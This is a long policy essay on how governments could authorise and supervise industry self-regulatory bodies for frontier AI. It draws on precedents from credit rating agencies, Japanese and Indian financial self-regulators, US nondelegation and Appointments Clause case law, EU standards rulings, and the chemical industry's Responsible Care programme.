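An agency that wanted recognition had to ask the SEC's staff for a letter. The Senate Banking Committee found that there was no formal application process and that some applicants had waited ten years for an answer. It called the main requirement a "Catch 22", because an agency needed a national reputation to be recognised but could not build one without recognition. In 1998 the Justice Department had warned that a similar test the SEC was considering would create an almost insurmountable barrier to new agencies. Only five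 agencies had recognition by September 2006, and two of them, Standard & Poor's and Moody's, took about 80% of the industry's revenue.

Credit rating agencies' reputations did not guarantee accurate ratings. Enron, an energy company, had investment-grade ratings from all three agencies recognised at the time until four days before it defaulted.

Congress replaced the test with a registration system on 29 September 2006, and the SEC put it into effect the following June through *Oversight of Credit Rating Agencies Registered as Nationally Recognized Statistical Rating Organizations* (2007). Under the bill that the Senate committee approved, an applicant would disclose its methods and past performance, and at least ten large institutional investors would certify that they had used its ratings for the last three years. The SEC would have 90 days to register the agency or begin proceedings to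 refuse it, and could refuse mainly if the agency lacked the money or management to do the work properly. An agency could therefore qualify without being widely known, but only after a few years in business.

Agencies that already had recognition had to apply again. InvestmentNews' *SEC names seven national rating agencies* lists the first seven to register, which were the five existing agencies and two from Japan. One of the Japanese agencies, Rating and Investment Information, had been trying for a decade. The SEC had sent both Japanese agencies recognition letters in May 2007, just before the new rules came out. All seven had therefore already been recognised under the old system, and the first round of registrations under the new test added no new agencies.

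The Frontier Model Forum could have a similar advantage in AI. Google suggests that the regulator it proposes could base some rules on the Forum's guidelines. If the statutory test were whether the industry already accepted a body's standards, the Forum would have a strong claim, partly because it has existed since 2023, longer than most possible rivals. A fairer test would use evidence that a newer group could collect within a year or so, such as statements from several independent evaluators that they had used its testing methods and found them helpful.

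### Japan certifies a seven-month-old association

Japan has required cryptocurrency exchanges to register with its financial regulator, the Financial Services Agency, since April 2017. In January 2018 thieves stole $530 million in digital coins from Coincheck, an exchange in Tokyo. The industry founded the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association (JVCEA) that March, and the regulator certified it as a self-regulatory organisation on 24 October. A month before the certification, thieves had stolen about $60 million from another firm, Tech Bureau, which had already received two orders to improve its business, according to the Oman Observer's *Japan grants cryptocurrency industry self-regulatory status*.

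The association had little track record, but all 16 registered exchanges belonged to it, and its first rules took effect the day it was certified (Baker McKenzie's *Japanese Financial Services Agency Accredits the Japan Virtual Currency Exchange Association* (2018)). A lawyer quoted by the Oman Observer said those rules were stricter than the law.

The count of 16 out of 16 was meaningful because Japan had registered the exchanges first, so everyone knew which companies to count. A government could do the same for AI by keeping a public register of frontier developers for a year before it authorises anybody to write their rules. The register would stop an association from drawing up its own list of the companies it claims to represent, though it would not settle where the threshold belongs.

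Speed was one of the main arguments for certification. The Next Web's *Japan grants cryptocurrency industry self-regulatory status* (2018) quoted the view that experts should write the rules because the industry moved so fast. But in 2021 the regulator gave the association an "extremely stern warning" at two meetings, partly because its rules against money laundering were late. The regulator also complained that it couldn't see how the association made decisions, according to minutes that the Financial Times obtained and CoinDesk (2022) reported.

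The association's judgement also came into question. It approved FTT, a token issued by the exchange FTX, and FTX's Japanese business began selling it in February 2022. After FTX collapsed, a lawmaker who had helped write Japan's crypto policy complained that the association had not told investors about the token's risks (Forkast). The association had, however, attached a monitoring condition to its approval.

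In December 2025 a working group of Japan's Financial System Council recommended moving crypto regulation into the country's main securities law. Only self-regulation had required exchanges to give customers information about each coin, and that information was often hard to understand or compare. Slides that the Financial Services Agency prepared for the group show broad agreement that the industry association's most widely applicable rules on how exchanges run their business should become law.

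The working group would keep the association and give it more to do. The association would check exchanges' decisions about which coins have a central manager and publish information about coins on its website. The group acknowledges in a footnote that the association needs radical strengthening. The association (JVCEA) and two other industry groups (JBA and JCBA) had promised this strengthening a few weeks earlier in *第6回暗号資産制度に関するWG説明資料（暗号資産業界の取組み姿勢について）* (2025).

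Japan's experience partly supports both sides of the argument. The association had rules ready within months of a large theft, and officials could later use the best of them as drafts for legislation. But complete membership gave the regulator little evidence of whether the association could do the work, and seven years later it still needed rebuilding. By October 2025 customers had more than 13 million accounts at Japanese exchanges, holding over ¥5 trillion. Withdrawing the certification then would have been far more disruptive than refusing it in 2018.

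### India asks for members of every kind

India's central bank, the Reserve Bank of India, published criteria in May 2024 for recognising self-regulators in financial technology. The industry includes online lenders, companies that help customers share their financial data, and firms that sell compliance software to banks. Membership is voluntary and a recognised body's rules bind its members only by contract, so recognition gives a body less power than authorisation would. But the criteria are among the few that a government has written for an industry whose boundaries keep changing.

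The Reserve Bank of India's *Framework for Self-Regulatory Organisation(s) in the FinTech Sector* sets no membership percentage. An applicant must have members of every size, at every stage of growth and from every kind of activity. An applicant that doesn't can submit a plan for getting them within a reasonable time, and the bank can refuse or withdraw recognition if the applicant fails to do so. Applicants may list companies that have said they intend to join, but must also have actual members from the start.

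Other conditions limit the influence of large firms. No shareholder may hold 10% or more of the body, and members have equal rights whatever fee they pay. At least a third of the directors, including the chair, must have no active link to a fintech company. Most of the remaining directors must represent companies that the bank doesn't regulate directly. This last condition is unusual and clever, because those companies have the least contact with officials and the most to lose if the boundary of regulation changes.

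Three bodies had applied to the Reserve Bank of India by August 2024. The bank recognised the Fintech Association for Consumer Empowerment (FACE), returned one application for improvement and was still examining the third (*Recognition of Self-Regulatory Organisation(s) in the FinTech Sector (SRO-FT)* (2024)). FACE is an association of fintech lenders and, according to its own website, its members accounted for about 80% of India's digital lending (Republic World's *Reserve Bank of India grants self-regulatory status to fintech association FACE* (2024)). This share is large, but it doesn't cover fintech companies that don't lend.

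The bank recognised a second body, the Unified Fintech Forum, formerly the Digital Lenders Association of India, in September 2026. The forum had 118 members at the end of June, including lenders, technology suppliers and credit bureaus (Prokerala's *RBI recognises Unified Fintech Forum as 2nd self-regulatory organisation for fintech sector* (2026)). The criteria may have led it to recruit more widely, as was intended, but both recognised bodies grew out of lending. The bank has not explained in its announcements how either body met the requirement to cover every activity.

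Some parts of the industry have their own bodies instead. Sahamati (2026) announced in June that the central bank had recognised it for account aggregators, which pass on customers' financial data with their consent. The fintech criteria also cover these companies, so they could belong to both kinds of body. Overlap is probably better than a gap. When the central bank's governor, Sanjay Malhotra, announced the second fintech body, he warned companies against building their businesses in the gaps between regulatory categories (NDTV Profit's *RBI Governor Announces United Fintech Forum As Second SRO For Fintech Sector* (2026)).

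Good criteria don't guarantee a suitable candidate. The Reserve Bank of India published conditions for a payments self-regulator in October 2020 but recognised one only in the financial year 2025–26, according to its *Recognition of Self-Regulatory Organisation for Payment System Operators*. A government that relied on an industry body for AI safety rules would need interim rules of its own in case it had to wait as long.

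### Authorisation that runs out

India's recruitment plan amounts to provisional recognition, since a body can start work with an incomplete membership and can lose its status if it doesn't improve. This suits a new field, where no candidate is likely to meet every condition at the start. The weak point is the phrase "reasonable timeline", because a body that has made some progress can always ask for more time. The Japanese case also suggests that regulators find it easier to reform a certified body than to revoke its certification.

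If a provisional authorisation expires after, say, two years, the body must show that it deserves another term, and officials can end the arrangement by doing nothing. Hassabis's voluntary phase has no expiry date.

Expiry has two drawbacks. A large developer could threaten to resign just before each renewal, as company A could in the hypothetical field of 30, and shorter terms would give it more chances to do so. Companies also need to know which rules will apply when a model they are training now is ready for release. If every rule lapsed with the body that wrote it, a developer might delay expensive safety work in the hope that the body wouldn't survive.

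A statute could reduce both drawbacks by keeping the rules in force under the supervising agency for a year after the body's authorisation ended. The agency would already have approved the rules, so it should be able to enforce them while it found another body or wrote replacements. A developer that destroyed the association would still have to follow its rules during that year, so it would gain less from threatening to destroy it.

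The same statute could require new membership counts when the field changes as well as at fixed intervals. A count every two years would miss the association whose share fell from 75% to 50% in a single year, so the agency could also count again whenever the number of frontier developers had grown by a quarter since the last count. A body that failed should probably have six months to recruit members before it lost any powers, because otherwise a sudden wave of start-ups could leave the industry without a working regulator.

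### Letting newcomers in

Automatic admission, which Google and Hassabis both propose, is the simplest remedy. It would stop existing members from rejecting a competitor or keeping it waiting for ten years, as happened to some rating agencies. But it would offer little protection if those same members controlled the threshold for admission.

New members also join too late to influence the rules already in place. They could be given the right to request a review of any existing rule within six months of joining. If the board refused, the supervising agency would decide. To avoid constantly reopening old arguments, a new member would have to show that the rule affected it differently from the companies that wrote it. A company that publishes its models' weights might be able to show this for a test designed for models that run only on their developer's own servers.

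Companies approaching the threshold need to be heard too. Thomas wants the definition to include start-ups that are developing new models, so that their interests are represented. He argues that taking part costs very little compared with computing power at the frontier. His argument is convincing for a company about to spend hundreds of millions of dollars on a training run, but less so for one that is still raising the money. Observer status, with access to drafts and a right to comment but no vote or fee, would suit a company at that earlier stage better.

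### Checking procedures before results

When nobody can tell which safety tests work, a government can start by checking whether the body publishes the reasons for its decisions, keeps records and follows its own methods. The 2006 law on credit rating agencies took roughly this approach. The Senate committee's bill barred the SEC from regulating how agencies reached their ratings, but the SEC could act against an agency that departed from its disclosed procedures.

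Google's plan to check labs against their own safety frameworks follows the same idea. Such checks don't favour any testing method, so they leave room for a newcomer with a better one. They also can't show whether a careful body's tests are any good.

Procedural checks are therefore safer as a first stage with an end date. During that stage, the body should collect the data officials will need to judge its results, much as the Senate bill required rating agencies to update their performance statistics every year. Suppose people discover 20 serious problems in members' models during the year after release, and the body's tests had found 15 of them (75%) beforehand. If independent evaluators with the same access had found 18, the body's tests would need work. Officials would also have to count false alarms, since a body could raise its detection rate by flagging everything.

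Hassabis proposes that the labs help to develop the first tests. The labs could then train their models to pass those tests, deliberately or not, which would inflate the early scores. He wants the body eventually to write tests that the labs haven't seen. Until it can, a high pass rate is weak evidence that the models are safe or that the body is competent.

### When a permanent body makes sense

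One sign that a field has settled is that different definitions of it produce nearly the same list of companies. Officials could draw up three lists, based on computing power, research spending and scores on tests of dangerous abilities. If the lists shared nine companies out of ten for several years, the choice of definition and who controls it would matter much less. If one list had five companies and another had 20, a permanent membership test would be premature.

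If a body has admitted several new companies and changed a rule because one of them objected, that is stronger evidence of openness than its constitution alone. If nobody new has joined in four years, officials should find out whether that is because training costs too much or because the rules keep companies out.

The body's tests should also have predicted problems in at least two generations of models, and outside evaluators should have reached similar results on the same models. A rule that needed a complete rewrite for each generation would suggest that the body hadn't yet found anything stable to measure. The supervising agency should have rejected or changed at least one important rule, because until then nobody knows whether it can.

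The supervising agency may not be the best judge of all this, because it approved the body's rules. The Senate committee's rating bill ordered the Government Accountability Office to report on competition, conflicts of interest and the quality of ratings three to four years after the law passed. Congress could ask for a similar review of an AI body before the body's second term expired, and require a new vote to make the authorisation permanent.

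## Whether government supervision makes privately written rules legitimate

Nearly every plan for an industry body that sets binding AI rules puts a government agency above it, and supporters often cite this oversight in answer to complaints about who belongs to the body. They argue that once the agency has approved a rule, the rule is the government's own, and the companies that drafted it were only advisers. Opponents reply that whoever writes the draft still decides which dangers it covers and which alternatives the agency never sees.

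American judges have dealt with a legal version of this dispute for ninety years. Under the private nondelegation doctrine, a private body may not make binding law unless the government keeps control of it. Anyone designing an AI body for the United States has to account for the doctrine, because a company that lost a decision worth billions of dollars would have good reason to challenge the body in court.

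### Two coal laws

In 1935 Congress tried to stop coal companies from undercutting one another on wages and hours. Under the Bituminous Coal Conservation Act, the producers of more than two thirds of the country's coal could agree on maximum hours with representatives of more than half of the miners. Those hours bound every company that accepted the industry's code. A company could refuse the code, but it then paid the full 15% tax on its coal, while companies that accepted got nine tenths of the tax back.

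James Carter, a shareholder in the Carter Coal Company, sued to stop the company from accepting the industry code created under the Bituminous Coal Conservation Act of 1935. In *Carter v. Carter Coal Co.* (1936), the Supreme Court struck the law down, mainly on a narrow reading of Congress's power over commerce, which it soon abandoned. Its other objection, which has lasted, was to letting companies regulate their unwilling competitors. The majority called this "legislative delegation in its most obnoxious form" because the two groups' interests were often opposed.

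The coal law's thresholds were close to those in EU farm law today, except that the headcount covered miners instead of producers. The thresholds did not affect the result, because the companies in the majority competed with the ones they were binding, and would have done so even if they had produced 95% of the coal. A larger majority may even be worse for the remaining firms, which have less chance of stopping a rule designed to ruin them. An AI association with 90% of the industry's revenue would have no more right to bind the others than one with 60%.

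However, an industry vote can lawfully block a government rule. In *Currin v. Wallace* (1939), the Court upheld a law that allowed compulsory inspection at a tobacco market only if two thirds of voting growers approved. The growers couldn't write the rules, so Congress had only put a condition on its own regulation.

In 1937 Congress passed a new coal law under which boards of producers would propose minimum prices and a federal commission could approve, reject or change them. Although the producers were presumably as self-interested as before, the Supreme Court upheld this arrangement in *Sunshine Anthracite Coal Co. v. Adkins* (1940), because the boards worked under the commission's "authority and surveillance" and the commission set the prices.

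### The horseracing authority's rules

Congress used a similar arrangement for thoroughbred racing in 2020. The Horseracing Integrity and Safety Authority, a private non-profit, writes national rules on doping and racetrack safety and submits them to the Federal Trade Commission (FTC). Originally the FTC had to approve any rule that was consistent with the statute, even if it thought the rule unwise. When people objected to the authority's rule on horseshoes, the FTC replied that it had no power to question the authority's view.

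In November 2022 the Fifth Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that this arrangement put the private body above the agency. Congress quickly gave the FTC power to "abrogate, add to, and modify" the authority's rules, closely following the law on FINRA. All three appeals courts that have considered the amended rulemaking provisions have upheld them, according to *Off to the Races* (2026) by the law firm FBT Gibbons.

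The amendment left the same people writing the rules and did not require them to change any rules. So under American law, the legality of private rulemaking depends mostly on whether an agency can overrule the people who write the rules, and much less on whom they represent.

Even under government supervision, a rule-writer's own interests can raise a problem of due process, the constitutional guarantee of fair treatment. In 2016 the D.C. Circuit, a federal appeals court, held that Amtrak, the passenger railway, could not help write binding standards for the freight railways it competes with for track. In 2018 the court removed an arbitration clause that could have forced the government to accept standards it opposed, and let the rest of the scheme continue.

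The horseracing authority survived a similar challenge partly because its statute bars people with a financial interest in racehorses from its board. Thomas's AI body could not use that defence, because its industry governors would have a current or recent association with a developer. It would have to rely on its independent majority and on the supervising agency's control.

### Penalties that come before review

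Private enforcement has troubled judges more than private rulemaking, because a penalty can cause harm before any official reviews it. FINRA sanctioned Alpine Securities, a brokerage, in 2022, and Alpine sued to challenge FINRA's constitutionality. While that case was pending, FINRA began an expedited proceeding to expel Alpine for breaking a cease-and-desist order. An expulsion would have taken effect before the SEC reviewed it, so Alpine might have gone out of business while waiting for the review.

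In November 2024 the D.C. Circuit barred FINRA from expelling Alpine without an opportunity for SEC review. The order was narrow, since FINRA could continue its proceeding and the judges did not decide whether FINRA's whole structure was lawful. The Supreme Court declined to hear the case in June 2025. The Justice Department had called the case an "especially poor vehicle for review" because Alpine had already won relief on its nondelegation argument (Venable, *Supreme Court Denies Certiorari to Decide FINRA Authority*, 2025).

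A refusal to clear a frontier model could have much the same effect as an expulsion. A company that earned most of its money from one product might lose its largest customers during a two-month appeal. If a private body alone made the decision, the company could cite Alpine's case to argue that an agency should have reviewed it first.

The Supreme Court considered private bodies again later that month in *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Telecoms companies must pay into a fund that makes service affordable for people who would otherwise go without. A private company makes the financial projections that the Federal Communications Commission (FCC) uses to set the payments. The Court upheld the arrangement because the FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and can revise its projections before they take effect. The company also made no policy and was "just doing arithmetic".

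Besides doing arithmetic, an AI standards body would make policy choices, such as how much a model may help an amateur virologist. A challenger could therefore argue that the Court's decision protects only technical assistance. But the Court stated the general rule more broadly, saying that an agency may take recommendations from private parties as long as it keeps the power to decide.

The Supreme Court then told the appeals courts to reconsider their horseracing decisions. The Fifth Circuit's new opinion, *National Horsemen's Benevolent and Protective Association v. Black* (Duncan, 2026), again upheld the authority's rulemaking but struck down its enforcement powers. The authority and its private contractor could open an investigation, demand records, search a barn and fine the owner before the FTC was involved. By June the authority's website listed more than 3,300 enforcement rulings.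 In one case, a vet who had forgotten about two buckets of a newly banned substance in a trailer was fined $5,000 and banned for 14 months.

The FTC could review a penalty afterwards, but the judges thought this was too late. Duncan compared the arrangement to a city that lets car enthusiasts pull over speeding drivers and write tickets, with the police reviewing only the fines. The FTC would also not review the cases of people who settled to avoid a long dispute.

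The Sixth Circuit, another appeals court, had upheld the same enforcement powers in December 2025, reasoning that the FTC could review penalties afresh and make rules for the authority's investigations. The Fifth Circuit answered that Congress had given enforcement to the authority, and that an agency cannot change a division of labour set by statute. Legislators writing an AI law could avoid the dispute by giving the agency control of enforcement in the statute itself.

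The Fifth Circuit suspended the effect of its decision, and the authority said it would ask the Supreme Court to hear the case. Oklahoma and other states had already petitioned against the Sixth Circuit's ruling on 15 May, according to the Supreme Court's docket for *Oklahoma, et al., Petitioners v. United States, et al* (2026). The Department of Justice's *Brief for the Federal Respondents* (2026), filed on 28 August, describes the authority as a private entity that proposes rules and assists the FTC. That description puts the authority in the advisory role that the Court has accepted since 1940, but the authority also searches barns, which goes beyond advising.

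### Whether the body's officials need a public appointment

The Washington Legal Foundation (2026), a law firm that campaigns for free markets, objects to FINRA however closely the SEC supervises it. Under the Constitution's Appointments Clause, the president nominates the most senior federal officers and the Senate confirms them, while Congress can let the president, the courts or heads of departments appoint the rest. FINRA enforces federal law and can end a broker's career, which the foundation regards as executive power. Since nobody at FINRA was appointed in either of these ways, the foundation concludes that its disciplinary orders are void.

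The foundation made this argument in *Kielczewski v. SEC*, in which William Kielczewski is asking the D.C. Circuit to overturn an SEC order that upheld FINRA's discipline of him. The court had not scheduled oral argument when the foundation filed its brief on 22 July 2026.

Closer supervision helps to satisfy the nondelegation doctrine by showing that a private body is subordinate, but the foundation uses the same supervision as evidence that FINRA is part of the government. It points out that the SEC can change or veto every FINRA rule, and that FINRA applies federal law because Congress requires it to.

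Washington Legal Foundation lawyers also fear that Congress could use private bodies to get around *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026), in which the Supreme Court held that the president can dismiss the leaders of independent agencies. They imagine Congress replacing the FTC with a "Federal Trade Corporation" that could ban a company from interstate business and whose governors the president could not remove. Thomas counts the same protection from presidential removal as an advantage of a private AI board.

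*One Problem with a FINRA-Like Regulator for Frontier AI* (Morgan, 2026) applies the argument to AI and concludes that a body like FINRA would be unconstitutional because FINRA itself is. Some judges and scholars share part of this concern. In Alpine's case, Judge Justin Walker called FINRA's hearing officers "near carbon copies" of the SEC judges whom the Supreme Court treated as federal officers in 2018. Ryan (2026) objects to appointments, the loss of jury trials and unsupervised private prosecutors at FINRA, the horseracing authority and the Public Company Accounting Oversight Board, which regulates auditors.

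The Fifth Circuit gave the best reply when it rejected the same argument against the horseracing authority. It applied *Lebron v. National Railroad Passenger Corporation* (1995), in which the Supreme Court held that Amtrak was part of the government for constitutional purposes because Congress had created it by special law to pursue public goals and the government kept permanent power to appoint most of its directors. The horseracing authority's founders incorporated it in Delaware shortly before Congress passed the racing law, and its own committee nominates its directors. The judges therefore held that it was private and that the Appointments Clause did not apply.

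FINRA can make a similar case. Its *Brief in Opposition* (2025), which answered Alpine, described FINRA as a private corporation carrying on a centuries-old tradition of self-regulation. The Fifth Circuit said of the imagined Federal Trade Corporation that the nondelegation doctrine would stop Congress from giving unsupervised power to a private body.

The Cato Institute's *Private Entities That Wield Public Power Aren't Exempt from the Appointments Clause* supports the foundation's position. It argues that judges should ask how much federal power a person holds, regardless of who employs them, because the government could otherwise escape constitutional limits by handing its powers to a company. The worry is reasonable, and the Supreme Court might eventually agree, but until it does, lower courts have good reason to keep applying *Lebron*.

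The Fifth Circuit's reply would protect an AI body less well if Congress created it. Thomas suggests that Congress might name the first independent governors in the statute, which would make the body look more like Amtrak. An existing association that chose its own board would be legally safer. The Frontier Model Forum or SAFA could therefore gain a legal advantage over a newly designed body for reasons unrelated to competence or fair representation.

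Congress could reduce both constitutional risks by letting the body's staff investigate but having properly appointed agency officials decide on serious penalties. *Between Contract and Command* proposes a milder reform for FINRA, in which the SEC or a federal court would decide the matter afresh when FINRA expels a firm or enforces federal law against non-members. FINRA would keep more freedom where firms had accepted its authority voluntarily. That distinction would be less useful for AI if every frontier developer had to join, because their membership would not be voluntary.

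### How EU judges treat private standards

Europe's counterpart to the nondelegation cases is *Meroni v High Authority* (1958). The High Authority, a forerunner of the European Commission, had let private bodies run a scheme that charged steel companies to hold down the price of scrap metal. Meroni, an Italian steelmaker, challenged a demand for payment and won. The European Court of Justice said that the authority could delegate clearly defined tasks that it could review, but not wide discretion, because that would shift responsibility for policy to someone else.

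A standard that defines acceptable bias or risk seems to require that kind of discretion. Defenders of Europe's standards system usually argue that companies may comply with the law in other ways, and that the Commission decides whether a finished standard has legal effect. But judges have become less willing to treat these standards as merely private documents.

In *James Elliott Construction v Irish Asphalt* (2016), crushed stone had swelled under a Dublin youth centre and damaged it, and the builder and its supplier disagreed about whether the stone met a harmonised standard. The EU Court of Justice held that it could interpret the standard because the standard was part of EU law, although a private body had written it. The Commission had requested the standard and supervised its development, and publication of its reference gave it legal effects.

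In *Public.Resource.Org v Commission* (2024), two non-profits had asked the Commission for free copies of harmonised standards, mostly on toy safety, and it had refused, citing the standards bodies' copyright. The court ruled that people have an overriding interest in reading standards that are part of the law. The AI Act's harmonised standards should therefore be open to the public once they have legal effect, but the ruling doesn't require CEN and CENELEC to reveal who employed the drafters.

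EU judges have attached public duties, such as free access, to finished standards without requiring much public control over who writes them. Free access helps a company that must follow a standard, but it comes after the text is settled, too late for a patient group to press for a stricter one.

### What approval leaves to the author

Political theorists have asked a broader question than the courts, which is whether a group that pursues its own interests can do the public's work. The sociologist Wolfgang Streeck and the political scientist Philippe Schmitter argued in 1985 that it sometimes can. In what they called "private interest government", the state gives an association public powers, and the association makes its members behave in ways that officials could not easily achieve alone. This depends on the state being able to step in if the association fails, which gives selfish members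 a reason to accept a rule that also serves other people.

On this theory, a government can tolerate a narrow association as long as its own threat to intervene is credible. For example, Australia's online codes improved after the commissioner refused weak drafts.

Fritz Scharpf, who developed the distinction between input and output legitimacy, offers supporters another argument, that people may accept a rule they had no part in writing if it solves a problem they care about. This is persuasive where the companies and the public want the same thing. AI developers don't want their models stolen, so a security rule drafted by their engineers could serve everyone fairly well. The argument is less persuasive for a rule on how long to test a model before selling it, since longer testing costs the developer money while the public bears much of the risk from a short test.

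Joshua Cohen and Joel Rogers argued in 1992 that governments should not take existing associations as given, because public policy affects which groups form and how strong they become. A government can therefore support groups that represent badly organised people. Authorising a body of AI developers would instead strengthen a group that is already well organised. The developers would gain staff, information and regular meetings with officials, while hospitals and consumers would gain nothing. After a few years the agency might depend on the developers even more than it did at the start.

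A simple bargaining model helps show how much it matters who writes a rule. The economist Thomas Romer and the political scientist Howard Rosenthal worked out the logic in 1978 for votes on public spending. Suppose no test is currently compulsory, AI companies would choose a two-week test before each release, and the supervising agency would choose eight weeks. If the agency can only accept or refuse a draft, the companies can propose two weeks, and the agency will accept because it prefers a short test to none.

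Suppose a body that included hospitals and insurers would propose six weeks of testing. The agency would accept that too, so having that body write the rule would add four weeks.

If the agency can rewrite drafts, the companies that write them have less influence. But rewriting takes staff and time, so the agency might do it only when a draft falls more than three weeks short of what it wants. If it wants eight weeks, the companies could propose five and expect the agency to leave the draft alone. The agency would set eight weeks regardless of who wrote the draft only if rewriting took no staff or time.

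| What the agency can do | Test length if companies write the draft | Test length if the mixed body writes it |
|---|---|---|
| Only accept or refuse | 2 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Rewrite, but only when the draft is more than 3 weeks short | 5 weeks | 6 weeks |
| Rewrite at no cost | 8 weeks | 8 weeks |

Supporters of supervision are therefore right that a strong agency makes representation less important. But any real agency needs time and money to rewrite a draft, so whoever wrote it always keeps some influence. The model also assumes that the agency wants what is best for the public. If the agency wanted a one-week test to please a president, a broadly representative body might protect the public better than the agency would.

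### When the agency cannot judge the draft

The model also assumes that the agency knows an eight-week test is better than a two-week one. An agency that doesn't know this has no good reason to insist on the longer test, even if the statute allows it to. If the companies sent it a 300-page draft with a weak test for biological risks in the middle, it might correct only the formatting and approve the draft.

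A regulator with the power to refuse approval may still know too little to see when it should. The US Federal Aviation Administration certified the Boeing 737 MAX in 2017, having delegated much of the technical work to Boeing's own employees. Two of the planes crashed within about five months of each other, killing 346 people, after an automated system called MCAS repeatedly pushed their noses down. The agency had the legal power to refuse the certificate, but an international panel of regulators concluded in 2019 that it had known too little about MCAS to assess it independently.

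Courts are badly placed to catch this problem because, in nondelegation cases, they mainly consider what an agency has the legal power to do. In the telecoms case, the Fifth Circuit complained that it knew of no documented instance of the FCC substantively changing the private company's proposals, but the Supreme Court reversed that decision and upheld the scheme. Thomas notes that the SEC rarely uses its power to edit the rules of self-regulatory organisations. The organisations may write good rules or negotiate changes before submitting them, but the SEC may also be missing faults.

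Before authorising an industry body, a government could test whether the agency that would supervise it can recognise flawed safety rules. Outside experts could put serious weaknesses into several draft rules, such as reliance on a cyber test that was in the model's training data, and the agency's staff would try to find them. If the staff found only two out of ten weaknesses, the agency would not be ready to supervise anyone. The exercise would cost very little compared with the damage from a failed safety rule, and the government could repeat it as staff left and models changed.

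The body should also give the agency the alternatives it considered, the test data behind its choice and any dissent from its technical staff. Otherwise officials could read the whole draft without learning that the body had rejected a stricter version because one company objected.

### Five powers for the supervising agency

When the Fifth Circuit explained why FINRA's position differed from the horseracing authority's, it listed several powers that the SEC has and the FTC lacks. The court expressed no view on whether FINRA's enforcement was constitutional, so giving another supervisor the same powers would not guarantee success in court. Those powers are still the best starting point, but Thomas's supervisor would lack one of them.

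| Power | SEC over FINRA | FTC over the horseracing authority | Thomas's AI supervisor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Change the body's rules | Yes | Yes, since the amendment | Yes, within limits |
| Add a rule the body didn't propose | Yes | Yes | Yes, if the body fails to respond adequately to a request |
| Investigate and punish firms directly | Yes | No, but it can review penalties | Yes |
| Remove the body's governors | Yes, for cause | No | No, but it can veto new ones |
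| Withdraw the body's authorisation | Yes | No | Not specified |

An AI agency would need the power to edit an industry body's rules, because if it could only refuse them, it would have to choose between a weak rule and no rule. It should also be able to edit or suspend a rule before it takes effect. FINRA's fast route for minor changes is harder to defend because those changes apply while the SEC is still deciding whether to reverse them. An AI statute could keep a fast route for updates to a test but let the agency suspend an update on the day it arrives.

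The power to propose rules matters when an industry would rather have none. Companies that don't want a standard on models used only inside their own laboratories can avoid one by never proposing it. Thomas's proposed deadline, backed by the agency's power to write the rule itself, would deal with this. But if Congress also adopts his limits on subject matter, it should draw them broadly enough to cover dangers that nobody has found yet.

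Courts are most divided over the power to enforce. An agency that can investigate companies itself doesn't have to wait for a private body to act against one of its own members. Any private decision that could keep a model off the market should also need the agency's approval. Penalties are usually suspended while a company appeals, but suspending a refusal to clear a dangerous model would allow its release. It would be better to keep the model unreleased and give the agency a short deadline to decide. If a model already in use became dangerous, the agency could issue an emergency order itself.

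The agency must also be able to withdraw the body's authorisation. The FTC can't do this to the horseracing authority because Congress named the authority in the statute. An AI law should set criteria and let the agency decide which body meets them, because the agency couldn't replace the Forum or SAFA if the law named either one.

Withdrawal would be so disruptive that an agency might never use it, so a power to remove individual governors is also useful. Thomas would leave removal entirely to the board, to protect the board from presidents. The SEC's power to remove FINRA governors for cause is a reasonable compromise. Under a similar rule, a governor could challenge a political dismissal in court, and the agency could remove one who had hidden a failed safety test even if friendly colleagues on the board would not.

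## Whether industry bodies favour their largest members

A supervising agency can correct a rule only if it notices the fault, and a rule that favours large companies can look just like a good safety rule. Suppose a new testing rule costs every AI developer $50 million a year. That is 0.25% of revenue for a company with $20 billion in revenue and 25% for one with $200 million. If the rule drives five of the small companies out of business, and the large one wins half of their combined $1 billion in annual sales at a 20% profit margin, it gains $100 million a year in profit, twice what the rule costs it, even if the tests never prevent an accident.

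A complex certification process could favour the largest AI companies by burdening their smaller competitors, an effect economists call raising rivals' costs. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic already have the lawyers, security teams and government contacts to get through such a process, as Axios pointed out, while start-ups and open-source developers would find it much harder. Aidan Gomez, a co-founder of the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected in September to letting "a small group of commercially aligned companies" write the rules (The Indian Express' *US FTC chair suspicious of calls for AI antitrust exemptions*). Gomez has a commercial interest too, because Cohere competes with those companies.

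The large developer may also have an honest reason to support the rule. If an accident would cost it $10 billion, and the tests cut the yearly chance of one by a percentage point, they save it $100 million a year on average. Its support for a strict rule is therefore weak evidence of its motives. But even a developer with this honest motive would spend less on safety than the public would want. If the same accident did $200 billion of damage in total, the tests would be worth $2 billion a year to society, but the developer would have no financial reason to spend more than $100 million a year on them.

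### What happened when chemical companies policed themselves

Chemical companies had a strong reason to prevent disasters at each other's plants. A 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people and damaged public trust even in companies that had nothing to do with it. The share of Americans with a favourable opinion of the industry fell from 30% in 1980 to 14% in 1990. Jennifer Nash, who studied trade associations' environmental codes, found that they appear in industries the public considers unsafe or untrustworthy. The public may be coming to see AI the same way.

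In October 1989 the main American trade association for chemical makers created Responsible Care, a programme that all its members had to adopt. It contained more than 100 management practices, such as a continuing effort to reduce waste, but each company set its own targets and assessed its own progress. The association could expel a company that persistently ignored the programme, but a decade later it had not expelled anyone.

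In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether the programme had reduced pollution. They used official reports of toxic emissions from 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted 246 chemicals by toxicity, then compared each plant's emissions with those expected of a plant of its size in the same line of business.

The members were larger and better known than other firms, and they polluted more than similar firms outside the programme. They also improved more slowly than non-members, but this gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox allowed for lasting differences between firms that their other measures might have missed. That test was weak because it relied only on companies that joined or left after 1990. The programme probably did not speed up its members' improvement, but the evidence that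 it slowed them down is much less certain.

The study is also limited because its models explained little of the variation in improvement, and members may have reported their emissions more carefully than other firms did. The whole industry also cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period. Lenox attributed this progress mainly to public pressure and greater efficiency, according to the Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002).

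Responsible Care's members made most of the industry's output but were only about a tenth of its firms. The association would therefore have met a requirement to represent a majority of output, but not a majority of firms. A regulator could not have learned from either test that the members polluted more than similar firms.

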